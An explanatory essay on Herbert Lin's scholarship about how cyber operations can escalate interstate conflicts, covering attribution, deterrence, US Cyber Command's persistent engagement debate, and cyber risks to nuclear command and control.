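# Herb Lin on cyber escalation, deterrence and crisis stability

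## How Lin thinks cyber operations can escalate a conflict

Herbert Lin is a senior research scholar at Stanford University who studies how cyber operations, artificial intelligence and other digital technologies affect national security. Since the 2000s he has written about what happens when states break into each other's computers as a matter of policy. Much of that work concerns escalation, in which a dispute becomes more dangerous than anyone planned. Lin thinks that governments easily misread cyber operations and are most likely to do so in a crisis, but he does not think that these operations always escalate a conflict.

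Lin has a doctorate in physics from MIT. According to Stanford University's biographical page, *Herbert Lin*, he worked on defense policy and arms control on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, and then at the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, until 2014. There he edited, with William Owens and Kenneth Dam, a 2009 study of cyber attack as an instrument of national policy. Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), published in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, sets out his account of escalation and is based on a chapter of that study, *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*.

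### Why spying and attack look alike

Lin defines an offensive cyber operation as any action against an adversary's computers or networks that harms the adversary's interests. Each operation needs access, a vulnerability and a payload, which he explains using a filing cabinet. Access is a path to the cabinet, the vulnerability is a lock that a thief can pick, and the payload is whatever the thief does once the drawer is open, such as destroying the papers or forging a signature. A weak lock is no use to a thief on Earth if the cabinet is aboard the International Space Station, and some military systems are similarly hard to reach. The avionics of a fighter aircraft are unlikely to have an Internet connection, and a submarine's administrative network may have one in port but lose it at sea.

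A cyber attack alters, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. Cyber exploitation collects information while leaving the system working normally, ideally without the owner ever noticing. Both use the same access paths and vulnerabilities and differ only in the payload, so a defender who works out how an intruder got in cannot tell from that alone whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

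The payload is also a poor guide to what an intruder will do later. A spy needs a channel for sending out stolen information. If the channel runs both ways, the spy can also use it to send in new instructions, so an implant (software left in the adversary's system) that copies files could later erase them. Sometimes the first payload is only a tool for surveying the machine and fetching another payload better suited to it. Even a defender who understands every line of the implant's code can learn from it only what the implant does now.

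Precise attacks depend on earlier spying, so better forensics would not remove the problem. To hit a particular system, an attacker may need to know its processor model, operating system build number, security patch history and antivirus settings, none of which satellite photographs show. Lin and Zegart add in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) that the attacker often has to prepare the target well in advance, for instance by installing a back door, and that a small change in the target's configuration can make the weapon useless. So a state that wants the option of a precise cyber attack in wartime usually has to break in during peacetime and keep its knowledge up to date, work that is mostly espionage and therefore looks like it.

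Chinese intrusions into American networks are a current example. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, describes the military hackers known as Volt Typhoon as positioning themselves in US power grids, water plants and transport systems. A separate operation, Salt Typhoon, entered telecommunications companies. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, criticize officials for lumping the two together. They argue that Salt Typhoon was espionage on a huge scale, while Volt Typhoon was preparation for disruption in a future crisis or war, although both used some of the same techniques. This counts against a strong reading of Lin, since analysts did tell the two purposes apart. But they did so in peacetime, with no deadline, and by judging Chinese aims as well as studying the intrusions. Access to a telephone network can also be useful for both spying and disruption. Jen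 Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, included severed telecommunications among the harms she feared from Volt Typhoon.

### Four kinds of escalation

Lin defines escalation as an increase in the scope or intensity of conflict, including a move from no conflict to conflict. He worries most about chain reactions, in which each side responds to the other until they reach a level of conflict that neither had contemplated. He distinguishes four kinds of escalation and takes most of this classification from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study of deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation that did not specifically address cyberspace.

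The simplest kind is deliberate escalation, in which a government intentionally raises the level of conflict, for example by shutting down a rival's military network to gain an advantage or punish an earlier act. In inadvertent escalation, one side deliberately does something it believes is not escalatory, but the other side sees it as escalatory. Suppose a government briefly knocks out a foreign ministry's website to show mild displeasure and expects a protest note. The other government mistakes the outage for the start of a larger attack and hits back much harder. The first government sees this response as wildly disproportionate and escalates in turn.

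Accidental escalation happens when an operation has direct effects that the people who ordered it did not intend. An attack on an air-defense network might disable a hospital because the planners did not know the two shared equipment. Catalytic escalation happens when a third party attacks one state while posing as another, or attacks both and lets each blame the other. Lin thinks such deception may be easier in cyberspace than with conventional weapons. He also expects a sensible instigator to wait for a period of tension, when leaders already think the worst of each other and check less carefully.

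Theories of nuclear escalation are a starting point, but Lin doubts that small adjustments will make them fit cyber conflict. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The first use of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon escalates a conflict under almost any circumstances, but whether a cyber attack does so depends on what it hit, where, and how much the target mattered. The response need not be confined to cyberspace. A government facing an attack that threatens the country's ability to function might respond with conventional force, though it might also hold back for fear of provoking something worse.

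### An old implant in a new crisis

Lin illustrates the misreading at the center of his argument with two imaginary states, Blue and Red. Well before any crisis, Red installs implants in Blue's critical networks to collect intelligence, and it can update them remotely. Blue's routine scans miss them. When relations deteriorate, Blue's leaders think military action is more likely and order more intensive scans of their most important systems. Their technicians find the implants and learn that the software has been there for a while, that it is sending Red very sensitive information, and that Red can change the software's function at a moment's notice.

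Red has done nothing new, but Blue discovers the implant during a crisis, so it seems to be part of the crisis. Blue found it this week because it looked harder this week. If Red would have had the implant in place whether or not it meant to attack, the discovery should raise Blue's estimate of what Red can do, which may be frightening enough, but hardly change its estimate of what Red intends.

Blue must now guess whether the implant is espionage or the start of an attack. A wrong guess means either retaliating against a state that was only spying or possibly losing the network just as fighting begins. The two governments may not agree on what has happened, since Blue may date the hostile act from when the implant was planted and Red from when it was activated. Blue's classification of the implant matters because, as *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* points out, a nation may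 tolerate being spied on far more readily than being attacked.

Meanwhile, Red has a strong incentive to spy more, because leaders in a crisis badly want to know what the other side is planning and may sincerely believe that knowing will calm the situation. Red's intrusions therefore increase just as Blue searches harder for them. Public opinion can make matters worse. In another of the 2009 scenarios, a rival copies sensitive but unclassified information from American military networks without damaging anything. The press reports 300 "cyberattacks", and the resulting anger pushes US leaders toward an aggressive response. In the same chapter, the implants that a frightened adversary discovers belong to the United States.

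These are invented cases, and Lin calls his remarks speculations. He says only that Blue could well see itself as the target of an attack. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) note that studies using observational data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. That finding is important to the debate over whether constant cyber competition is stabilizing, but it is less directly relevant to Blue's problem, which begins with an implant that has not yet attacked anything. Buchanan and Cunningham also report that scholars think cyber capabilities could destabilize a crisis between the United States and China, partly because attack preparations are hard to tell from espionage.

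### Finding out who did it

In practice, Blue would have to work out that the implant is Red's, which the story so far assumes it knows. Attribution means deciding which machine, person or politically responsible party was behind an operation, and Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) shows how much those answers can differ. In his example, someone attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The person at the keyboard is George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned that activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was causing him problems, but they did not talk about hacking.

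Which answer a government needs depends on its goal. It needs to identify the machine to stop the damage, and Karen's innocence doesn't matter for that purpose. It needs to identify George to prosecute him, and the party ultimately responsible to deter the next attack, because that party could replace George. (In the version Lin published in the *Journal of International Affairs*, an organization such as a hacking-for-hire company can also take George's place.) Forensic skill cannot settle who is ultimately responsible. A state may tolerate, encourage, direct or employ hackers, and governments have not agreed on how much involvement makes it answerable, so naming the responsible party is partly a political decision.

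Technical attribution relies on clues the operation left behind. All-source attribution combines them with all other available information, including intercepted communications, human informants, the history of earlier intrusions and who stood to gain. The result is a judgment, never proof, but weak clues can add up. Lin compares them to several independent radars that each report a faint target in the same place. If each of three radars had a 40 percent chance of a false alarm there, the chance of all three being wrong together would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, provided their errors were independent. An intruder can undermine that independence by planting several false clues that point to the same culprit.

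Lin's 2012 article lists the things that make attribution hard:

- techniques that investigators have never seen before
- an intruder who leaves no forensic traces
- operational security so good that other intelligence sources pick up nothing
- an unknown motive, or a political climate that gives no hint of one
- a need to respond before investigators can finish

If most or all of these are present, attribution is virtually impossible. Lin adds that all of them are rarely present together, and he thinks the problem is less hopeless than people often claim. He is more exact later, in the 2016 paper, where he writes that "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution." His example is the security company Mandiant, which in 2013 tied an espionage campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese military. Its analysts drew on Internet addresses in Shanghai, keyboard language settings, the choice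 of target industries and the unit's recruiting. They also had intrusions going back to 2006 to study, whereas Blue would not have seven years to attribute an attack.

A government short of time relies on what it already believes. In one of Lin's scenarios, Blue blames Red because of Red's general attitude toward it. Blue easily finds evidence that fits and attributes the lack of any trace of Red to Red's technical skill, so no evidence could clear Red.

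The intruder is uncertain too. Lin explains that it may not know which mistake gave it away last time, and that it may make new ones if it switches to unfamiliar tools. It can never be sure of staying hidden, and he thinks the possibility of deterring hostile cyber operations depends on that risk. One good way to identify an intruder is to be inside its networks beforehand, as the United States reportedly was in North Korea's before the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Such monitoring can keep a government from blaming the wrong state, but it also requires implants in a rival's systems, which is what alarmed Blue in the first place.

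### Reasons to strike first

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. With nuclear weapons, it depends heavily on forces that would survive a first strike. A country with missile submarines safely at sea, for example, could still retaliate after any attack. Lin asks whether anything similar holds in cyberspace, and part of his answer is reassuring. He sees no conceivable way for one state (Red) to eliminate, or even seriously degrade, the ability of another (Blue) to carry out cyber attacks. Blue can launch them from anywhere, including third countries, and some of its implants may already be in Red's systems. A pre-emptive cyber attack by Red would at best keep Blue's specialists busy for a while. Red would also seldom know when to launch one, because Blue's preparations would be mostly invisible.

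That weakens one motive for pre-emption, which is to disarm the other side's hackers, but another remains. If Blue is preparing a conventional attack, Red can see the troops moving and might use a cyber attack to delay and disrupt them.

Access to a target can also be lost, which strengthens the case for acting early. Lin observes that the time for gathering intelligence on targets runs short once open fighting begins, and in a crisis Blue may find and delete an implant before Red can use it. Red's cyber forces as a whole would survive anything Blue did to them, but Red might lose the particular access it wanted for the first day of a war if Blue scanned thoroughly. Buchanan and Cunningham write that leaders who expect to be the target face a similar pressure to use force before their military networks degrade. Lin leaves open whether an assured ability to retaliate through cyberspace is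 enough to keep a crisis stable.

### Signals and ceasefires

Governments in a crisis try to show each other what they want and where they will stop. Limited military action does this poorly even in conventional war, and Lin argues that in cyberspace the other side may not notice the signal at all. Criminals and curious teenagers break into networks all the time, so a modest government attack is hard to pick out. Claiming credit helps only so much when communications are uncertain and neither side trusts the other. Lin mentions US Cyber Command's interest in "loud" weapons that identify their owner, as national markings identify a military aircraft. The designers would have to keep the mark from alerting the target's defenses too early and prevent a third country from using it.

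Limits on cyber operations are also hard to agree on. In conventional conflict, a red line usually concerns a type of weapon, a place or a target. Lin finds it hard to imagine a class of cyber weapon whose mere use would be wholly unacceptable, and cyberspace has no obvious equivalent of a border. A red line would therefore have to concern targets, such as power grids and banks. But banks are constantly under attack, so the line would have to depend on the amount of damage, which may take a long time to measure. Meanwhile, leaders under pressure to act may assume the worst. It is also hard to identify the protected computers, because putting a digital tag on each one would show other would-be attackers where to aim.

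Private citizens can also complicate a conflict. After a US reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, hackers in both countries attacked websites in the other. A government targeted by such "patriotic hackers" may assume that they have official approval, and may doubt that any effort to stop them is sincere. It may sometimes be right, since a state can disguise its own operations as theirs.

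All of this makes a cyber conflict hard to end. Leaders would have to negotiate over electronic channels that the fighting may have made unreliable, and each side would need to know that the other had stopped. Satellites and sonar can track conventional forces from outside an adversary's territory, but almost nothing about cyber forces can be observed from there. One side might therefore break into the other's networks to check that it is standing down, and the other might mistake the intrusion for a new attack. Patriotic hackers may keep attacking even after their governments sign an agreement. Criminals, who were never party to the conflict, have no reason to stop, and either government may mistake their attacks for a violation by the other.

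A ceasefire might require each side to deactivate the implants it has left in the other's systems, which *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* compares to clearing mines. A state can do that only if it knows where its implants are and can still communicate with them, which may rule out implants that operate entirely on their own. It must also decide how much to disclose about its intrusions. A full account might persuade the other side that it means to comply, but would also help that side defend itself, or attack, if the ceasefire failed.

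## What deterrence can prevent, and whether constant cyber competition is stabilizing

When states deter each other from attempting intrusions, they also remove the risk that those intrusions will be misread. Deterrence means persuading an adversary to hold back, either by threatening to retaliate (punishment) or by convincing it that the attempt would fail (denial). *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict* describes both methods as weak when states rely on cyber means alone.

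To punish an attacker, a state has to identify it and then find something in that country's networks that its leaders would hate to lose. A country that depends little on computers has few such targets, and it probably guards the best of them well. Because the attacker knows when its attack will come, it can also change its defenses just beforehand. This makes the victim's intelligence about those networks out of date, and the victim cannot retaliate precisely until it has collected more. Denial is also difficult because, although good defensive technology exists, decades of experience suggest that it is very hard to get a whole society to install it and use it properly.

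In his 2012 article, Lin considers the worry that the United States has more at stake in cyberspace than its adversaries. He answers that an adversary must still take conventional retaliation seriously, even if the United States has a higher threshold for using it. An attacker may also fear blowback, or harm to itself from its own attack. Economic interdependence makes this more likely, since a country that has lent the United States a great deal of money has good reason not to wreck the American financial system. Lin adds less traditional threats against leaders personally, such as draining their bank accounts or revealing an old scandal.

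He thinks such threats may deter operations meant to do large-scale damage but are unlikely to deter small ones, which by definition do not cause either side maximum pain. Suppose a rival steals the designs of one American company every week. The rival knows that no single theft would justify a missile strike or damage the American economy enough to hurt the rival's own investments. So nothing that might deter it from a devastating attack deters it from these thefts, even though the total loss after ten years may be enormous.

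### Persistent engagement

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, published a vision statement aimed at this gap. Its premise is that adversaries are gaining ground through continuous operations too small to start a war. The command's answer, called persistent engagement, is to contest adversaries continuously in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict. To "defend forward" is to do this as close as possible to where hostile operations begin.

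American operators would go after the computers and accounts the weekly thief works from, which hackers often reuse, rather than wait for the theft to end and then threaten punishment. This can work even if the thief doesn't fear punishment, because it has to spend time rebuilding and guarding its own systems instead of stealing. The command also hoped that each side would learn from repeated encounters what the other would tolerate, which would make cyberspace more stable.

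In *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'* (2018), Lin and Max Smeets, a researcher who studies military cyber forces, agreed that the accumulation of small attacks was the major security problem in cyberspace. They also accepted that fear of escalation might have made earlier policymakers too cautious. But the vision does not contain the word "escalation", and they thought it went too far in ignoring deterrence, which the United States still needs against unlikely attacks with severe consequences. They doubted that a country more powerful in cyberspace is necessarily more secure, and warned against taking on too many opponents, pointing out that Muhammad Ali won 56 of his 61 professional fights but did not fight everyone at once.

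### Four ways it could turn out

Smeets and Lin developed this criticism in a chapter of *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* and summarized it in *An outcome-based analysis of US cyber strategy of persistence and defense forward*, from CISAC, the Stanford center where Lin works. They consider four possible outcomes, based on whether the strategy would leave the United States more or less powerful relative to its adversaries and whether it would make cyberspace more or less stable.

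| | More stable cyberspace | Less stable cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| **More powerful US** | Friction makes hostile operations harder, and rivals do not escalate because they fear a conventional response | Rivals who are losing ground become noisier and more aggressive |
| **Less powerful US** | The summary describes no path to this outcome | The United States overextends itself against too many opponents |

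Cyber Command hoped for the top-left outcome, and some supporters expected things to get worse before they got better. Smeets and Lin think this could plausibly happen if the command lacks capacity at first and improves with practice. It could also happen if rivals step up their attacks for a while and then tire of it, but they think that is much less likely because rivals usually adapt and new ones keep appearing. They also doubt that publishing the strategy would frighten anyone. Paul Nakasone, the general about to take over Cyber Command, had just told the Senate that America's adversaries did not fear it.

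The top right case is the most interesting because American success could itself cause the instability. Smeets and Lin compare it to the Islamic State, which tried to organize attacks abroad as it lost territory in Iraq and Syria. The attacks did not change the balance of power, but they showed that people still had to fear the group. Instability could also arise more simply, if foreign officials used the American strategy to lobby for bigger cyber budgets or if more American operations weakened international norms against such behavior. Allies might also object if they found their networks being used in someone else's fight. Smeets and Lin were less worried about overextension because the Defense Department had said it would concentrate on Russia and China.

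They admit that they did not pay enough attention to the risks of leaving US strategy unchanged, even though they had written that failing to respond to small attacks would have strongly negative consequences over time. Their analysis therefore gives reasons to worry about persistent engagement, but it cannot show that the older, more restrained policy was safer.

### A Chinese version of the American vision

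In 2021 Lin published *A Hypothetical Command Vision Statement for a Fictional PLA Cyber Command* in Lawfare (the PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is the Chinese military). He took the American command vision statement and replaced "U.S." with "China", making few other changes. The result commits China to cyberspace superiority and to continuous operations that shape its adversaries' behavior. Lin stresses that there is no evidence China plans to issue such a document. He wanted Americans to notice how they would react if it did, and suspected that they would be very alarmed.

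Lin argues that norms, the voluntary rules of conduct that the US State Department was promoting abroad, must apply to every country. One example is not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. So if the United States may use military cyber operations to advance the rules it prefers, China may do the same for its own, which include censorship and the supremacy of the Communist Party. Lin much prefers the American rules, but he thinks China sincerely regards its own as stabilizing, and that Washington would look hypocritical if it called such operations legitimate only for itself. He suggested that Cyber Command could reduce the problem by stating that it would not violate the norms on infrastructure and computer emergency teams.

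Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses and one of the theorists behind persistent engagement, replied in Lawfare's *Initiative Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms*. He argued that a command vision only describes how a commander intends to use forces, while higher-level documents set national policy. He quoted seven of these, from 2011 to 2021, that commit the United States to international norms, and argued that repeating those commitments in the vision would be redundant. He also thought a Chinese equivalent of the vision would be unsurprising and not necessarily alarming.

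Fischerkeller's more important point was that military activity can create norms. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each spent about two decades watching what the other did and did not do with its forces. They came to understand, mostly without saying so, that neither would directly attack the other's troops or harass its strategic forces. Diplomats sometimes filled gaps, as with a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Fischerkeller expects constant contact in cyberspace to produce similar understandings.

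Lin (2021), in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, begins by saying that he struggled to find anything to disagree with. He accepts that other states will probably develop strategies like the American one, and that the United States may well be justified in using its own to contain China. The disagreement that remains is narrow:

- **Reciprocity.** Fischerkeller thinks the United States should expect rivals to compete persistently and need not be alarmed. Lin is alarmed, and observes that US government documents already treat such Chinese behavior as a threat. On Fischerkeller's logic, he says, Washington has no grounds to object, yet it does.
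- **How foreigners read American documents.** Fischerkeller thinks the higher guidance settles what US policy is. Lin replies that rivals will not search all of it for reassurance, and may come to believe their worst interpretation of whatever a subordinate command publishes. A few extra sentences of caveats would cost almost nothing.

Lin is more persuasive on the second point, since his remedy would take so little effort. On reciprocity, he shows that the American position is inconsistent, but not that the strategy is destabilizing. He also does not answer the Cold War precedent, which Fischerkeller's case for stability depends on heavily.

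People who call cyber operations stabilizing may mean that these operations have rarely led to armed conflict, that states in steady competition come to observe tacit limits, or that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. These claims need different evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

### Have cyber operations led to armed conflict?

Cyber incidents have rarely, if ever, escalated between states. Healey and Jervis (2020) accept this after reviewing the evidence in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, although they usually side with the pessimists. The main publicly known military response to hacking is an Israeli strike on a hacking cell run by Hamas, which is not a state, and Israel gave a warning so that the building would be empty. They also cite what may be the most comprehensive statistical study of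 cyber incidents, by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, who found that rival states tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, and usually in kind.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan offer the best explanation, which is that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalation. A state may not have one ready when a sudden crisis begins. Their effects are uncertain and often limited, and using one may reveal the vulnerability it depends on, which the victim can then fix. The victim also has few suitable military responses. Public opinion may also limit escalation. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had the same effect, such as a destroyed power plant, but were carried out in different ways. People were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack.

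Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 partly fits this picture. Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022), in *Putin’s invasion of Ukraine didn’t rely on cyberwarfare. Here’s why*, conclude that cyber operations do not win wars. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, a preliminary review by the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that Russia gained little from them, but mainly credits Ukraine's defenses. If that is right, denial may work better than Lin and his colleagues expected in 2009, at least for a country with plenty of warning. The war provides less evidence about escalation, because Russia massed its troops on the border before invading, so nobody had to wonder whether an implant meant war was coming.

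Lin does not deny that cyber operations have seldom led to war, and his account of escalation allows for governments that hold back. One can also accept this record without supporting persistent engagement. Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue for a defensive posture in which the United States shares intelligence, repairs its systems and avoids pre-emptive cyber strikes on great powers.

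### Does competition settle into tacit limits?

Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett are the main proponents of this view. They argue that rivals have already tacitly agreed on upper and lower bounds because both want to avoid violence, and that repeated interaction makes the bounds clearer. Their evidence is mostly the Cold War analogy and the fact that cyber competition has so far stayed below armed conflict. But the great powers have avoided armed conflict of any kind with each other for decades, so cyber restraint may be a result of that wider peace.

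The latest assessment, Healey and Snyder's *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), is unfavorable. Eight years after Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, they see no obvious fall in hostile activity, and the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. Cyber commanders' reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary backed down. Healey and Snyder allow that there may be secret successes against particular campaigns, but even a series of these would not amount to stability.

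They also explain why limits might fail to form. In a 1980 experiment, Robert Axelrod found that tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, won a repeated game in which mutual cooperation left both players better off than mutual betrayal. That works when both players can recognize a betrayal, but in cyberspace they often disagree about what counts as one. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. Americans saw the interference as an unprovoked attack, and US operators later disrupted Russia's main troll farm, so each side could believe it was retaliating.

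Whether constant competition is stabilizing depends heavily on what the rivals want. Healey and Snyder distinguish balanced competition, in which nobody seeks overall control, from limited competition for dominance, in which each side avoids war while hoping eventually to impose its own rules. Limits are easier to maintain in balanced competition, because each side can decide that escalation isn't worthwhile. In a competition for dominance, the loser has to concede a great deal, so both sides take more risks before giving way. US officials increasingly talk about dominance, which Lin called unsustainable in cyberspace in 2012. Healey and Snyder suggest that rivalry might calm down if, among other things, the United States accepted Chinese regional hegemony. That would be one way to reach a more stable cyberspace with a weaker America, the outcome for which Smeets and Lin's summary gives no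 path.

Hostile activity might have grown even faster without persistent engagement, so none of this proves that the policy failed. But its supporters promised more stability, and there is little public evidence of it. Healey and Snyder point out that a drop in Chinese theft of commercial secrets, one of the steepest known declines in hostile activity, followed sustained political pressure from the Obama administration.

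Lin's position is milder than theirs. He doubts that rivals will see American operations as an attempt to establish tacit limits, but he does not say such limits are impossible. His earlier work explains why signals sent through cyber attacks so often go unnoticed.

### Can a cyber operation help end a crisis?

Jensen and Valeriano think cyber operations can be stabilizing. Their preferred real-world example is from June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. Donald Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of Iran's restraint was due to the cyber attack and how much to the cancelled airstrikes.

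They also ran a wargame experiment with 400 people, including 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials. Each participant read about a crisis between two fictional nuclear-armed states and recommended a response. The researchers randomly varied whether cyber options were available and whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations, which made four groups of 100. Only 20 participants initially wanted to escalate. When the rival did not seem to be using cyber operations, 57 of those with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 of those without. When the rival did seem to be using them, there was little difference, at 41 and 44. The researchers also scored how escalatory participants' final responses were. About 30 percent of those with cyber options chose an above-average level of escalation, compared with about 45 percent of those without.

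Having cyber options seemed to moderate people's choices. But the clearest effect on their initial preferences disappeared in the situation Lin worries about, where a government thinks it has found its rival's hackers during a crisis.

Fischerkeller makes the sharpest criticism in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* He accepts the finding that everyday cyber competition rarely escalates, which supports his own theory, but he objects to applying it to crises, when leaders are short of time and think war is likely. By his count, none of the disputes in the dataset that Valeriano, Jensen and Maness used was a crisis. He also criticizes Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 account of their simulations, because participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw any options, and the researchers decided which options counted as de-escalatory. Jensen and Valeriano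 conceded that they did not know how an opponent would perceive these moves, which is the main question for Lin.

Wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 also suggest caution. Each involved 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, players launched cyber attacks only after they had used conventional weapons, and many said they held back because they feared escalation. Officials may therefore see cyber attacks as more dangerous than the public does, although the players could be wrong about whether an attack would cause escalation.

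Fischerkeller and Lin do disagree about reversible attacks, which the attacker can undo. Lin wrote in 2012 that a government anxious to avoid a violent response would naturally choose smaller attacks on less provocative targets, and perhaps more reversible ones. Fischerkeller thinks reversible attacks are a mistake in a crisis. He draws on Thomas Schelling, the Cold War theorist of bargaining, who argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A state that uses a reversible attack can still back down, so its opponent may conclude that it lacks resolve and push harder. Lin's suggestion was more tentative than this criticism implies, since he warned that it had all the uncertainties of escalation control elsewhere. He leaves open whether cyber operations can sometimes calm a crisis.

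### When the calm might end

Healey and Jervis argue that these disagreements persist partly because people are describing different circumstances. In fairly peaceful times, they say, cyber operations act as a pressure release because leaders can act without killing anyone. They describe three ways this could change. Cyber competition could itself spark a crisis as economies come to depend more on computers. A crisis with some other cause could persuade leaders to use powerful cyber weapons they had been saving. And once war seems likely, the usual effect could reverse, so that cyber weapons tempt leaders to strike early. Healey and Jervis call this last possibility the "escalation inversion".

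As evidence that competition is intensifying, they cite the growth of the Pentagon's central cyber force from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Some of that growth reflects the larger number of computers to attack and defend, but they argue that behavior has become bolder even where the technology is old. Hackers stole information from both US presidential campaigns in 2008, but Russia did not publish stolen emails to influence an election until 2016.

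The escalation inversion is harder to test, because cyber-capable great powers have not yet faced each other in a crisis that seemed likely to end in war. But it could happen without decisive cyber weapons if leaders believed that moving first would help and that their best access might soon disappear. Healey and Jervis also draw a warning from Kreps and Schneider's reassuring survey, because an adversary might think it can get away with a cyber attack if Americans are reluctant to retaliate. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to start a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space, and to do so before the other side, "are enormous". They think the temptation would be stronger if leaders believed that such an attack could disable the other side's nuclear command systems.

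## Cyber operations against systems that serve nuclear forces

Lin's 2021 book, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, covers everything from the laboratories that maintain American warheads to the aircraft and missiles that carry them. Its most dangerous cases involve attacks on nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which includes the satellites and radars that detect missile launches, the command posts that interpret the data, and the links that carry a president's orders to nuclear forces.

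In a December 2021 talk on the book, Lin started from two rules of nuclear command. Forces must always be able to carry out a proper order to use nuclear weapons, and must never use them without one. The rules can conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch might also stop an authorized one. Lin thinks military officers care more about "always" and civilians more about "never". By his account, the codes that unlocked Minuteman III missiles in the mid-1970s were all zeros.

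Cyber operations threaten both rules. An adversary might deliberately disable part of the nuclear force, so that the president orders retaliation and nothing happens. Or the United States might escalate by mistake, perhaps as far as using nuclear weapons, because it misreads an intrusion that had no nuclear purpose or that someone staged to provoke a response.

### Weapons that fail when needed

Lin's evidence for the danger of sabotage comes largely from a 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. Testers working for the Defense Department broke into weapons systems under development using fairly simple tools. They got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. In another system, they made the operators' screens display an instruction to insert two quarters to continue. Program officials still said their systems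 were secure.

NC3 seems more secure against cyberattack than the weapons. Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), an essay drawn from the book, reports that many senior commanders consider the cyber threat to NC3 "fairly minimal", mostly because its parts communicate over old point-to-point wiring and have few connections to other systems. But the Pentagon is replacing it with a networked system that will do more, and Lin argues that each added function makes a system more complex and therefore harder to secure. Even the old system has had serious faults without being attacked. In 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for an hour.

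In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) thinks a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down another country's nuclear command is fanciful, because nuclear states have several overlapping systems and could find other ways to send orders if they had time. He says an attacker would get a "pause button" at best, which could still be valuable to a state planning to destroy the other side's missiles during the pause. Escalation by mistake is easier to cause, because an intrusion can lead to it without damaging anything.

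### Breaking in to check that no attack is coming

Suppose the United States and Russia are in a crisis, or already fighting a limited conventional war, and American technicians find Russian hackers inside NC3. (Lin's scenario works equally well with China.)

The Russians broke into American command networks because they were afraid the United States might be about to use nuclear weapons, and those networks are a good place to look for signs of it. They know they have no plan to damage anything, and they can wait if they find no sign of a coming strike.

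American leaders know only that an intruder is inside the system they would need for retaliation. Like Blue in Lin's earlier example, they cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. A Russian government planning a nuclear strike would want to disrupt that system first, so American leaders have to consider that possibility. They might shut down some links, put bombers on alert or issue a nuclear threat. The Russians, who were spying to look for signs of nuclear preparations, would then see some. If the Americans had also expelled them from the network, the Russians would have lost their best means of learning that their own spying had prompted the preparations.

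Acton points out that China and North Korea, as well as Russia, have reasons to enter American nuclear networks in peacetime. If technicians find a North Korean implant during a crisis with Russia, American leaders will naturally suspect Russia. The government made a similar mistake in February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Lin also worries that terrorists might attempt catalytic escalation under a false flag.

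### Attacking a satellite that has two jobs

Conventional and nuclear forces depend on some of the same military systems, which is called entanglement. Lin's examples of these dual-use systems are American early-warning satellites and AEHF military communications satellites. The early-warning satellites detect the launch of intercontinental missiles, but they can also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars.

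Suppose China is fighting a conventional war with the United States and uses a cyber attack to disable an early-warning satellite. China has an ordinary military reason to do this, since the satellite helps American forces detect incoming Chinese missiles. Chinese commanders know they are trying to win a conventional battle. They may not have thought much about the satellite's role in warning of a nuclear attack, or they may expect the Americans to understand that their aim is conventional.

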